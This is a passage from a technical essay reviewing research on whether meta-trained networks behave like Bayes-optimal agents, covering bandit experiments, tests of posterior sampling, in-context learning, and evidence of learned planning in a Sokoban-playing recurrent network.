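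The resulting player explores too much near the end. Suppose someone pulls an untried arm with a uniform prior, abandons it if the first pull loses, and otherwise keeps pulling it forever. The expected discounted reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × (2/3) × 19, or about 6.83, over an expected discounted time of 1 + 0.5 × 19 = 10.5. The ratio is about 0.65. The Gittins index is the highest such ratio, so the untried arm's index is at least that high. On the last pull, a player who follows the index would therefore choose the untried arm over one known to have an expected reward of 0.6, while the Bayes-optimal player would choose the known arm because the untried arm's expected reward is only 0.5.

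The approximation probably has little effect on the published comparison. With two arms and 2,000 pulls, Lattimore found the finite-horizon index and the exact solution almost indistinguishable. But researchers could have used the exact solution for the win-or-lose bandits. With 20 pulls, there are only 8,855 combinations of wins and losses at which the player has to choose. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) lists a 1964 exact solution for 25 pulls, computed on a machine with 54 kilobytes of memory, and reports solving games of up to 4,440 pulls on an ordinary PC. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) compares the exact solution with the finite-horizon index for games of up to 70 pulls, so exact solutions were available for games of this length.

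The trained bandit agents therefore earned nearly the same reward as a very strong reference player, which is a slightly weaker result than matching the Bayes-optimal player. Because the measure is an absolute difference, it would also have penalized a network that did better than the reference.

### What the reviewers asked for

The published reviews of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* are favorable, but several question how much the result rules out. One reviewer asked why anyone would expect these systems not to be Bayes-optimal on such simple problems, and called the analysis mostly confirmatory. The authors replied that the match in behavior was expected, but that theory predicted little about how a trained network organizes its memory. By that account, the paper's contribution rests mostly on the structural comparison, where the evidence is less clear.

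The reviewer who doubted φ also asked for a baseline with little memory. Mikulik and colleagues added networks without recurrence that saw only a window of recent steps, and short windows hurt performance badly. For the dice and for one of the Gaussian prediction tasks, a window as long as the episode recovered almost all of the lost performance. In other tasks performance leveled off, so an agent can have ample information about the past without learning to use all of it. The team reported only these agents' performance, so the experiment doesn't show whether approximate simulation would distinguish them from a Bayesian agent. Another reviewer asked for a comparison with a learner that updates its weights by gradient descent, but the team didn't have time to run it.

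The reviewer who called the work confirmatory also suspected that the failed reverse mapping might reflect accidental correlations the networks had learned, which do no harm in training but would matter elsewhere. The authors replied that agents trained on 20-step episodes kept working surprisingly well when run for up to 1,000 steps, though nobody could explain how. This suggests that the agents had learned a general rule for updating their memory. Running longer episodes isn't quite the test the reviewer had proposed, though, because the tasks still come from the training distribution.

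The conference abstract describes memory-based meta-learning as "a general technique" for approximating Bayes-optimal agents, even for task distributions that nobody can model. A reviewer objected that 100 million training steps on a simple bandit were no evidence for this, and that games such as chess need lookahead. The claim was then softened to "might serve as a general technique". The meta-reviewer recommended acceptance but doubted that problems with exact solutions resemble important problems.

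### Networks trained to predict

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a wider range of tasks and tested whether a different training signal would produce states that look more like beliefs. Both agents had a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a "bottleneck" of 4 to 16 numbers, through which everything that affected the agent's action had to pass. One was an ordinary RL² agent, trained only on reward. In the other, the recurrent layer and bottleneck learned to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate policy, trained on reward, used the bottleneck's contents to choose actions. The prediction loss also penalized large changes in the bottleneck from one step to the next.

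There is good reason to expect networks trained on reward to differ from those trained on prediction. A network trained on reward needs to distinguish two histories only if they call for different actions or have different values. A predictor must distinguish any two histories that imply different futures, which is closer to tracking a Bayesian belief.

On a two-armed bandit with 40 pulls, both agents came close to the Bayes-optimal return. However, the RL² agent's states did not match the ideal ones, and as in the earlier study, the error was large when mapping from beliefs to network states. The predictive agent's bottleneck layer matched best in both directions. A narrow layer alone doesn't explain this match, since the RL² agent had one of the same size and its error was significantly higher. The predictive agent's recurrent layer did not resemble a belief. Learning to predict produced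 a belief-like summary in the bottleneck as the policy's input, while the recurrent layer still held extra detail.

The pattern was much the same in bandits whose rewards changed over time, in a task where a cart had to find a hidden goal, and in most versions of the Tiger problem. In the Tiger problem, the agent chooses between two doors, one hiding a treasure with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a penalty of 100. It can also listen for the tiger, at a penalty of 1, and hears the correct side 70% or 80% of the time. Kuo and colleagues added a version in which the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step, so earlier evidence becomes less reliable. With 70% accuracy and a moving tiger, only the predictive agent came close to the optimal return.

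RL² also failed in the "oracle bandit", which resembles the game with ten doors and a note. One of ten arms gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. An eleventh arm identifies the good one by giving a tenth of its number as a reward, so 0.3 means arm 3. The agent has six pulls. Pulling the eleventh arm first and then the good arm five times earns 25.55 on average, before discounting. Trying the ordinary arms one by one until the agent finds the good one earns only 14.4. The RL² agent learned to pull the eleventh arm first but didn't consistently use the information it gave. So besides lacking a tidy memory, standard meta-RL agents sometimes fail to reach the Bayes-optimal policy in tasks where they must give up immediate reward for information and then act on it.

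Kuo and colleagues argue that better representations also generalize better. They trained both agents on the moving tiger with 70% accuracy and tested them at 80% without further training. The predictive agent averaged −15.94 and the RL² agent −25.56. An agent that only listened would score −15.7 over 30 steps or −17.4 over 40, the range of episode lengths for this task, so the predictive agent could have earned its score without any idea of where the tiger was. The RL² agent did worse than that, so it must have been opening doors it should have left closed. In another test, agents first learned oracle bandits in which the good arm was always among the first five, then moved to ones in which it was among the other five. The predictive agent adapted faster.

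Removing the penalty on changes in the bottleneck made the match with the ideal states worse in most tasks, and much worse in the oracle bandit. Letting the reward signal help train the recurrent layer brought no consistent improvement. These results support the view that prediction shapes the representation, but they don't establish that the representation caused the better play. The predictive agent also received a richer training signal, which could have improved its memory and decisions in other ways.

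### What a network stores and what it acts on

Kuo and colleagues list several studies that decoded beliefs from recurrent networks, including one by Lambrechts and colleagues, and point out that decoding only measures a correlation. A bandit agent could store every outcome in a number like h, which halves at each step, and still choose by staying with an arm after a win and leaving it after a loss. A decoder would recover the exact belief from this agent, even though the agent's choices depend only on the latest outcome. Transformers receive the whole record at every step, so decoding the belief from their activations tells us little unless it works better than decoding it from the raw record.

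If an agent plays almost optimally, its behavior already shows that its choices depend on the history in roughly the way the Bayesian belief requires. To test whether the pattern a decoder finds drives those choices, an experimenter has to change the pattern. Suppose an arm has won five times and lost once, and the experimenter changes the belief-related part of the network's state to the pattern for one win and five losses. The network should leave the arm if it acts on this pattern, and stay if it acts on some other trace of the history.

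The reverse mapping in the 2020 study is an experiment of this kind, though Mikulik and colleagues don't present it that way. They placed the ideal agent's state into the network and recorded what the network did next. For the uniform coin, the predictions were fairly close to the ideal ones (0.030, against 0.152 in untrained networks), which suggests that trained predictors rely on their leading components. For the bandits, training barely reduced the reward gap in any of the four tasks, and in the uniform one the gap grew from 0.045 to 0.104. This doesn't show that trained bandit agents ignore the decoded belief, because the procedure also overwrote the rest of their memory with averages. A cleaner test would change only the components that encode the belief.

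Engineers can also design the network so that its actions have to depend on a particular summary. The policy in Kuo and colleagues' predictive agent receives only the bottleneck. In *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), the policy of a recurrent agent receives two quantities meant to represent the agent's estimate and its uncertainty, instead of the raw hidden state. With such a design, the agent is known to use the summary, but researchers still have to check that the summary matches the correct posterior, because a quantity labeled "uncertainty" may not be calibrated.

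An ordinary meta-trained network may also retain details that a belief leaves out, such as whether heads-tails-heads or tails-heads-heads occurred. On 20-step episodes from the training distribution, these details barely affect the coin predictors' outputs, since those outputs are nearly ideal after typical histories and the ideal output is the same for both sequences. But training doesn't penalize any effect the details have in situations it never covers, so in those situations the network could behave differently after two histories that call for the same belief.

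## Where trained agents depart from Bayesian behavior

A network that remembers the order of past outcomes can still act like a Bayesian, as long as the order doesn't affect its choices. Chen, Du and colleagues tested whether transformers trained to predict the best arm of a bandit choose the same way regardless of order. In theory, this training produces a posterior sampler, but their transformers failed nearly every test, even in cases where they earned about as much reward as Thompson sampling.

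### Two conditions on a posterior sampler

The basic network is a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), a design by Lee and colleagues. It learns to predict the best arm from its context, a record of past pulls and rewards. At each point in the context, the network gives every arm a probability, and its loss is −log of the probability it gave the best arm.

Chen and colleagues used three kinds of bandit. The Gaussian bandits had five arms whose rewards followed bell curves, and the Bernoulli bandits had five arms with win-or-lose rewards. The linear bandits had ten arms whose payouts all depended on the same two unknown numbers, so pulling one arm gave information about the others. Contexts contained up to 500 pulls, or up to 200 for the linear bandits.

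A posterior sampler for these tasks has to meet two conditions:

- **Invariance.** Contexts with the same sufficient statistic must give the same action probabilities. For the Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits, the statistic is the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm.
- **The martingale property.** If the network's own predictions generate the next pulls and rewards, its expected future action probabilities must equal its present ones.

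The martingale property holds because Bayesians can expect their beliefs to change, but not to rise or fall on average. Someone who gives an arm a 45% chance of being the best, but expects the next reward to raise that to 50% on average, should already give it 50%.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran an earlier, similar test on language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They showed 50 outcomes from a biased coin to models such as GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, then had them generate more. When the models generated 25 outcomes, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100, they fell outside that range more often. With Gaussian data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated from Bayesian behavior.

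Long generated sequences are a harsh test because the chance of an error grows with each step. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues therefore kept most of their sequences short, whereas Chen and colleagues used continuations of 50 to 450 pulls.

### How large the violations of invariance are

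Chen and colleagues changed contexts in two ways that preserve the sufficient statistic. Sorting rearranges the pulls from the lowest reward to the highest. Replacement gives each arm a new set of rewards with the same total, and applies only where rewards can take any value. For each test, they used 5,000 new bandits, measured how far the change moved the network's action probabilities, and tested the hypothesis that the average shift was zero for every arm. All the tests on DPT rejected this hypothesis, with p-values from about 0.0002 to below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

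A p-value depends on the sample size as well as the size of the effect, but here it is possible to separate them. The test statistic equals 5,000 × s², where s is the average shift measured in standard deviations of the shift across bandits. (With several arms, s is the largest value that any weighted combination of their shifts gives.) In a five-armed bandit, an s of only 0.04 is enough for rejection. The published p-values for DPT on contexts recorded in advance correspond to the following values of s:

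| Bandit | Change to the context | s after 50 pulls | s at the longest context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Sorting | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian | Replacement | 0.46 | above 0.53 |
| Bernoulli | Sorting | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Linear | Sorting | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Linear | Replacement | 0.12 | 0.22 |

These shifts are modest relative to their spread, but s doesn't measure how much probability moved. If sorting typically changes an arm's probability by 0.01, an s of 0.3 means an average shift of about 0.003.

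Averaging over bandits also hides much of the order sensitivity that the test is meant to detect. If a network gives too much weight to recent pulls, sorting the highest rewards last pushes it toward whichever arm produced them. In the Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits, each of the five arms is equally likely to be that arm, so the shifts cancel. A network that treated the arms alike would pass the test however sensitive it was to order. The rejections therefore mean that sorting favors particular arm numbers on average. This still violates the condition, because a posterior sampler would show no shift at all, but s could greatly understate how much the order of the context matters.

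The altered contexts are also very different from the training data. In a Bernoulli context with 25 wins and 25 losses, only one arrangement in about 126 trillion puts all the losses first. In the Gaussian bandits, rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, so about one in 370 deviates from the mean by more than 0.9. The replacement noise is uniform between −1 and 1, which makes deviations that large occur about one time in ten. A network could therefore fail these tests and still be almost perfectly Bayesian on contexts like those it was trained on.

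### Continuing the game from the network's own predictions

DPT predicts actions but not rewards, so it can't generate the continuations required for the martingale test. Chen and colleagues therefore trained two variants that also predict rewards. DPT' learns to predict the best arm and its reward. GDPT learns to predict the next pull and reward in records of Thompson sampling. Each test started from one fixed context and used 5,000 continuations.

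DPT' failed every martingale test, and even a perfectly trained DPT' would fail, because its reward labels always come from the best arm. In the two-pull game with a known arm at 0.55, the untried arm has a 0.45 chance of being the better one. If the network samples that arm, it should predict a win with probability 0.5. A network that has learned the rewards of best arms would instead predict 0.775, the average win rate of an untried arm that is better than 0.55. Because its imagined rewards are too high, its probability for the untried arm rises from 0.45 to 0.51 on average after one imagined pull.

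GDPT's labels come from the arms actually pulled, so it doesn't have this bias and its results are more informative. It failed all the Gaussian and linear tests, and all the Bernoulli tests that started from contexts recorded in advance. When it had collected the starting context itself, it failed 13 of 15 Bernoulli tests, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094 in the other two. Some of the drifts were small, with s only 0.04 to 0.07 from Bernoulli contexts of 50 pulls. From contexts of 300 or 400 pulls, s was mostly above 0.5, but that doesn't mean the probabilities moved further. A belief barely changes after hundreds of pulls, so even a tiny steady drift is large compared with its spread.

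In the Gaussian bandits, GDPT's performance closely matched Thompson sampling's, but it chose actions with different probabilities. This is possible because different choices can earn similar rewards. Chen and colleagues conclude that matching Thompson sampling's performance is not evidence of posterior sampling.

### Making the network ignore order

Chen and colleagues then tested whether sensitivity to order explained the failures. They removed the transformer's information about each pull's position in the context, let every position attend to every other, and averaged the results at the end. These changes made the output independent of order, so sorting no longer affected DPT or DPT' in the Gaussian bandits. Both still failed every replacement test, and DPT' still failed every martingale test. Chen and colleagues infer that order sensitivity is not the main source of the failures.

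The replacement result supports that inference, though the replaced rewards are unusual. The result could arise because a network can ignore the order of rewards and still summarize them incorrectly. For example, if it squares each reward before averaging, rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, while rewards of 0 and 1 give 0.5, even though both pairs have the same total. The martingale result adds less support, because removing order sensitivity doesn't remove the bias in DPT's reward-predicting variant.

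Ignoring the order of past data doesn't make a predictor Bayesian, as Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) prove for several transformer designs in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*. Suppose a coin predictor starts with a 1/2 probability of heads, then moves to 2/3 after a head or 1/4 after a tail. With only one past toss, it has no order to ignore. Yet it gives "heads, tails" a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 and "tails, heads" a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, while any prior over coins would make the two equally likely. In the paper's experiments, transformers forced to ignore the order of past data predicted worse than an ordinary transformer.

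The small size of the network may also have contributed. It has four layers and 32 numbers per position, which gives it about 50,000 weights in its main blocks. The 80,000 training bandits have 400,000 payout parameters in total, so the network can't have memorized them and has to compress what it learns. Chen and colleagues didn't report whether a larger network would do better.

### What a violation costs

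Given enough data, a test of whether a network is exactly Bayesian will reject any trained network. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) instead propose measuring the size of the departure by the predictor's excess log loss over the ideal Bayesian. When the data come from the Bayesian model, this excess equals, on average, the KL divergence between the two predictions. They also show that the average excess loss from presenting data in one arbitrary order equals the excess loss of the predictor averaged over all orders, plus a nonnegative term due to order sensitivity.

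After 256 coin tosses, the language model Qwen2.5 had an excess loss of 0.020 bits per prediction in its 7-billion-parameter version and 0.011 bits in its 14-billion-parameter version, with 1% random guessing mixed into the predictions. Giving a fair coin a 58% chance of heads produces an excess loss of about 0.020 bits. Chlon and colleagues accept that the models aren't exactly Bayesian but argue that they are close enough to compete with a Bayesian predictor. For a bandit agent, the corresponding measure is lost reward, and GDPT lost very little by departing from Bayesian behavior in the Gaussian bandits.

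### An optimal agent also fails the martingale test

The invariance condition applies to Bayes-optimal agents as well as posterior samplers. The best action depends only on the belief and the number of pulls left, so an optimal agent makes the same choice in any two contexts with the same length and sufficient statistic, unless there is a tie. It may then use the order of past pulls to choose between equally good arms.

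The martingale property doesn't apply to Bayes-optimal agents. In the same two-pull game, the optimal agent tries the unknown arm first and stays with it only after a win, so its probability of choosing that arm falls from 1 to an expected 0.5. A Thompson sampler's probability of choosing the unknown arm starts at 0.45. If it pulls that arm, the probability becomes 0.6975 after a win or 0.2025 after a loss, which average to 0.45. If it pulls the known arm, the probability doesn't change.

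The difference arises because the Thompson sampler chooses the unknown arm with a probability equal to the posterior probability of a fixed fact, that this arm is the better one. The optimal agent's choice also depends on the value of information, which falls as fewer rounds remain, so its action probability isn't the probability of any such fact.

A failed martingale test therefore counts against DPT and GDPT, whose training targets are posterior samplers. It would not count against an RL² agent, which is trained on reward and should fail the test. Researchers could still apply the test to an RL² agent's beliefs if they can decode them. In the two-pull game, pulling the unknown arm moves its estimated payout from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, but the expected value of the estimate stays at 1/2 whatever policy the agent follows.

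### When there are too few training tasks

A network can also behave like a Bayesian whose prior covers the wrong set of tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on sequences of colored balls drawn from a limited number of urns, and on two other kinds of task. They compared each network with two ideal Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor's prior contains only the training urns, while the generalizing predictor's prior covers the distribution the experimenters drew those urns from.

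The two predictors can disagree. Suppose all the training coins landed heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and a new coin lands heads in 95 of 100 tosses. The memorizing predictor assigns almost all its probability to the 80% coin, so it predicts heads with probability of about 0.8, however many more heads follow. A generalizing predictor with a uniform prior over the coin's bias predicts heads with probability 96/102, or about 0.94.

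With few training tasks, the networks behaved like the memorizing predictor, and with many they behaved like the generalizing one. With an intermediate number, they generalized at first and then switched to memorizing as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff between accuracy and complexity. The memorizing predictor has a lower loss on the training tasks, but it is more complicated, so a network needs more training to learn it. Their model treats the network as a weighted average of the two predictors and has three adjustable parameters. It predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without using the networks' weights.

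*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds the same two phases in a simplified mathematical model. With few training tasks, the loss on new tasks rises as training continues, and with many it falls steadily. The boundary lies roughly where the loss on new tasks is six times the training loss.

If an agent will meet only its training tasks, memorizing them is the better strategy, because the agent only has to recognize which task it is in. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares ideal predictors on sequences from 128 tasks. A predictor that estimated each sequence's statistics from scratch needed about 10,000 symbols to catch up with the best memorizing predictor. So a network that adapts poorly to a new task may be making sound inferences from a prior that is too narrow.

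An unbalanced set of tasks can cause a different failure. *Connect the Dots* (2026) analyzes a game with two actions and a signal that shows which one is right. A Bayesian would follow the signal and ignore how often each action was right in the past. But a simple policy trained on reward can also raise its score by favoring whichever action is right more often, regardless of the signal. The paper proves that training leads to a policy that follows the signal if the tasks are sufficiently balanced, and to a fixed preference that generalizes poorly if they aren't. The second policy isn't Bayesian under a different prior, because its preference affects choices that the signal already determines.

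### Longer episodes and unfamiliar rewards

The LSTM agents that learned 20-step tasks kept working for up to 1,000 steps, but other agents have performed less well beyond their training length. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two versions of an agent that makes repeated runs through a small grid world, one trained on histories of 300 steps and the other on histories of 1,500. At the tenth run, where the shorter histories end, the 300-step version had the higher return, 0.834 against 0.751. By the fiftieth run, its return had dropped to 0.532, while the 1,500-step version's had risen to 0.980.

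This departure is easier to interpret than the failed hypothesis tests. An ideal agent should not get worse as it gathers more evidence about the same task, because it could always ignore the new evidence. The 300-step agent lost much of its earlier improvement, and its safety costs rose about fourfold.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025, *When Greedy Wins*) found a less visible problem in language models that they trained on five-armed bandits with 50 pulls and tested on bandits with 300. Before each choice, the model read a summary of how often each arm had been pulled and its average reward, then wrote out its reasoning. The summary contains the sufficient statistic, so these agents satisfy invariance by construction, and any departure from Bayesian behavior must come from how they use the summary.

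One group of models received a reward for choosing the same arm as UCB, a standard algorithm that adds an exploration bonus to each arm's average. In a test on Gaussian bandits, the 7-billion-parameter model slightly outscored UCB, averaging 1.05 per pull against 1.04. But in six of 64 episodes (9.4%) it never chose the best arm after pull 150, compared with three (4.7%) for UCB and none for Thompson sampling or the untrained model. With so few episodes, the difference from UCB could be due to chance.

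The model's written reasoning is better evidence, because it shows a formula that would cause this behavior. UCB's bonus is C × √(log t / N), where t is the number of pulls so far, N is the number of pulls of that arm, and C is a constant, set to 0.5 in the experiment. The bonus grows with t while an arm goes unpulled, so UCB eventually returns to it. The trained model usually replaced log t with log(N + 1), which doesn't grow unless the model pulls the arm. For an arm with two pulls, UCB's bonus rises from 0.70 at pull 50 to 0.84 at pull 300, while the model's stays at 0.37. If an arm's first few pulls happen to give low rewards, the model may never try that arm again.

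A Bayes-optimal player sometimes gives up on the best arm, so an agent that does the same isn't necessarily departing from Bayesian behavior. But a policy suited to 50 pulls will explore too little in a game of 300.

*When Greedy Wins* also reports errors that can't be justified this way. A model trained to copy worked UCB calculations began to make more arithmetic errors at pull 51, just past the length of its training episodes. Another model, trained only on rewards of 0 and 1, made systematic mistakes with negative rewards and often made choices that didn't match its own calculations.

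### Short memories, and exploration by accident

An agent must hold the sufficient statistic to act on the right belief. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) varied how much text a transformer could read while it played three-armed bandits whose payouts stayed fixed for 30 rounds on average. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent that knows the best arm scores 1, the transformer scored 0.70 with a window of 1,024 tokens (the units in which it reads text), 0.55 with 64, and −0.05 with 32. Thompson sampling scored 0.61. In a grid world, where each round takes up more text, shrinking the window to 256 tokens was enough to lower the score from 0.67 to 0.12.

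The decline wasn't perfectly steady, since the bandit agent did best with 256 tokens, at 0.79. A longer memory helps only if the network learns to use it during training. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that an agent with a 200-step window scored lower on unseen grid worlds than one with a 400-step window.

Rentschler and Roberts report that exploration also disappears when tasks stop repeating. When payouts changed after every round, their agent scored only 0.04. A Bayesian agent wouldn't explore in this setting either, because information about a task has no value once the task has ended.

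Rentschler and Roberts's most surprising result was that agents trained to maximize only the current round's reward still explored in the bandit tasks. A Bayesian agent with that goal would play greedily, but these agents explored and did about as well as those trained to look ahead. Their choices varied widely at first and less as evidence accumulated, a pattern Rentschler and Roberts call "pseudo-Thompson sampling". They suggest that the network's outputs depend so intricately on the details of a long context that they act like random draws. If so, errors in estimating values can produce exploration that looks Bayesian, and an observer who saw only the choices might wrongly conclude that the agent was sampling from a belief.

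### Imperfect amortization or a mesa-optimizer?

Departures from Bayesian behavior show that training hasn't stored a perfect policy. They would favor the mesa-optimizer view only if they were more likely in an agent that searches than in one that doesn't.

Most of these failures occur at the edge of the training data, and they favor amortization only slightly over a learned planner. Performance falls when histories outgrow the training length, arithmetic errors increase at pull 51, and a model trained without negative rewards performs poorly when it receives them. We would expect such failures from imperfect amortization, which fits a function to examples. But a learned planner could fail in the same way, because its parts would also be fitted to examples. If it counted wins correctly only up to pull 50, it would still search after that point, but it would choose badly because its beliefs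 were wrong.

A departure would more strongly suggest a mesa-optimizer if the agent competently pursued something other than its training objective, like the maze agent that navigates skillfully to red objects. The nearest case here is the model in *When Greedy Wins* that was rewarded only for agreeing with UCB but collected more from the arms than UCB did. The paper gives a simpler explanation than that the model learned to pursue payouts instead of imitation. Late in an episode, UCB nearly always picks the arm with the highest average payout, so a greedy rule earns most of the imitation reward and is easier to learn than the full formula.

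A planner with limited look-ahead would make a more distinctive error. If it considered only two pulls at a time, it would try an untried arm whenever the known arm paid less than 5/9, whether two pulls remained or fifty. Researchers could look for that pattern in a trained agent's choices, but an agent that had stored 5/9 as its threshold would show it too.

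## Whether the agent searches when it acts

One reviewer of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* agreed that the networks imitated Bayesian inference well, but noted that choosing an action may still be hard even when an agent has a sufficient statistic. The choice is easy in a two-armed bandit, where the optimal value function is smooth and simple, but hard in chess and Go. Programs for those games look ahead for this reason, and the reviewer did not think the trained networks could do that.

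In chess, both players can see the whole position, yet finding a good move is difficult. An agent could likewise hold exactly the right belief about its task and still need either a search or a very good stored rule to act well.

A stored rule can perform surprisingly well, even in chess. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), from Google DeepMind, uses chess as its test case because neither naive search nor memorization can solve the game. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), this line of work produced a transformer that plays at grandmaster strength without search. The transformer learned from training examples to approximate answers that a conventional engine had found by searching.

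"Without search" here means that no program outside the network generates and compares moves. The network might still look ahead internally. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence that a different chess network does so, at least for a few moves. Strong play could therefore come from either a stored rule or a learned search, even in a game that seems to require search.

### A puzzle that punishes careless moves

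The best evidence that ordinary RL can produce an agent that searches comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one push can trap a box in a corner and make the level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 900,000 of these levels. Their training algorithm was model-free, so the networks were given no model of the game and no planning procedure. The most successful design, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), is a recurrent network that keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. It runs its three layers three times before each move, which lets information spread from square to square. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of unseen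 levels in the easiest set. Three designs with built-in planning structure solved between 56% and 84%.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects on behavior, and one of their tests checked whether an agent benefits from extra time. They made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board doesn't change during those steps, so the agents had more time to compute but no new information. The DRC agents then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. An ordinary LSTM, the type of network that Mikulik and colleagues trained on bandits, did not improve.

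Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and measured a 4.7% gain from six extra steps. They found that the agent often walks in circles before it makes an irreversible push. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so circling increases the total only if it leads to better moves later. The agent's internal plan, which the researchers could partly decode, changed 60% faster while the agent circled.

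### A plan that researchers can read and change

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside the agent. They define planning as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on them.

The researchers trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the network's state at each square. One probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Another did the same for the agent's movements. Both did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets.

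The arrows also changed in ways that suggest the agent was evaluating routes. In some levels they first traced an obvious route that was blocked, then shifted to a longer one that worked. When the agent stood still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, the arrows became steadily better at predicting its later moves.

To test whether this plan guides behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' vectors to the network's state so that it represented the long route. When the routes were for the agent to walk, it took the long one in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed, compared with about 30% for random vectors of similar size. When the routes were for pushing a box, the success rates were 56–81%, compared with 4–32% for random vectors.

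The network therefore represents a plan and acts on it, but it may not have searched for that plan. An amortized function could map a board to a complete route, and changing that route inside the network would still change the agent's moves. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't do this, because they found no sign that it held several plans at once and no representation of each plan's value.

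### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the mechanism through the network's weights and reached the opposite conclusion in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

The DRC's hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. In 59 of them, which the paper calls path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will later move off that square in a certain direction. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, two squares have high numbers in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others the more distant future, so the network can store two different moves for a square that two boxes will cross at different times.

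The network builds a route as follows:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets mark the first squares of possible routes beside them.
2. Other weights extend each segment by one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Weaker connections between channels add turns, so routes run straight where they can.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The weights that extend a route also carry these back along it, which erases the failed segment and lets an alternative emerge.
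4. Where two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

Building a route from both ends saves time. If each pass adds one square at each end, a route of eight pushes takes four passes instead of eight.

Experiments support the last two steps in particular. In one level, where a growing route ran into a wall, the researchers made the negative numbers at the wall positive, and the network planned straight through it. The same change, repeated on plans from 512 levels, prevented the erasure in 85% of cases in the long-range channels and 49% in the short-range ones. In another level, which had two equally good routes, the researchers cut the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active.

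The researchers also tested whether the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next. They erased what these channels had retained from the previous step and let the network recompute their values without it. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

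Finally, they edited channels in 10,000 situations and counted how often they could change the move the agent was about to make.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, pooled over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
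| Box directions, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The next-action channels have the highest scores, but these are the least informative about planning because the channels only pass on a move the network has already chosen. The box channels' score is more informative because those channels hold the plan. The agent channels score lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

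### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude in the 2025 paper that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist and that this network is one. They cite its planning process and what they regard as a learned value function. However, whether the network represents an objective is a separate question from whether it searches.

The case for search is strong. After seeing a level, the network generates partial routes, holds incompatible ones at the same time, drops those that fail and selects among the rest. This fits the 2024 paper's definition much better than the earlier evidence did.

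The selection is cruder than a textbook planner's, though. Routes compete square by square, and the path channels don't add up the reward that a whole plan would earn. In one experiment, the researchers planted two unfinished routes in the network's state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, but it chose the shorter one when the longer had three squares left and the shorter had two. Short routes normally win because they are the first to connect.

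The researchers don't yet understand the whole mechanism. They found no clear meaning for 21 of the channels, and they can't explain when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes the chosen route for no apparent reason. However, they found the same main components in four other DRC networks trained from different random starting weights.

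Their account also let them improve the network. It had trained on 10 × 10 boards (counting the outer walls) and failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, because the numbers in the path channels faded before a route was complete. When they multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, the network could solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25.

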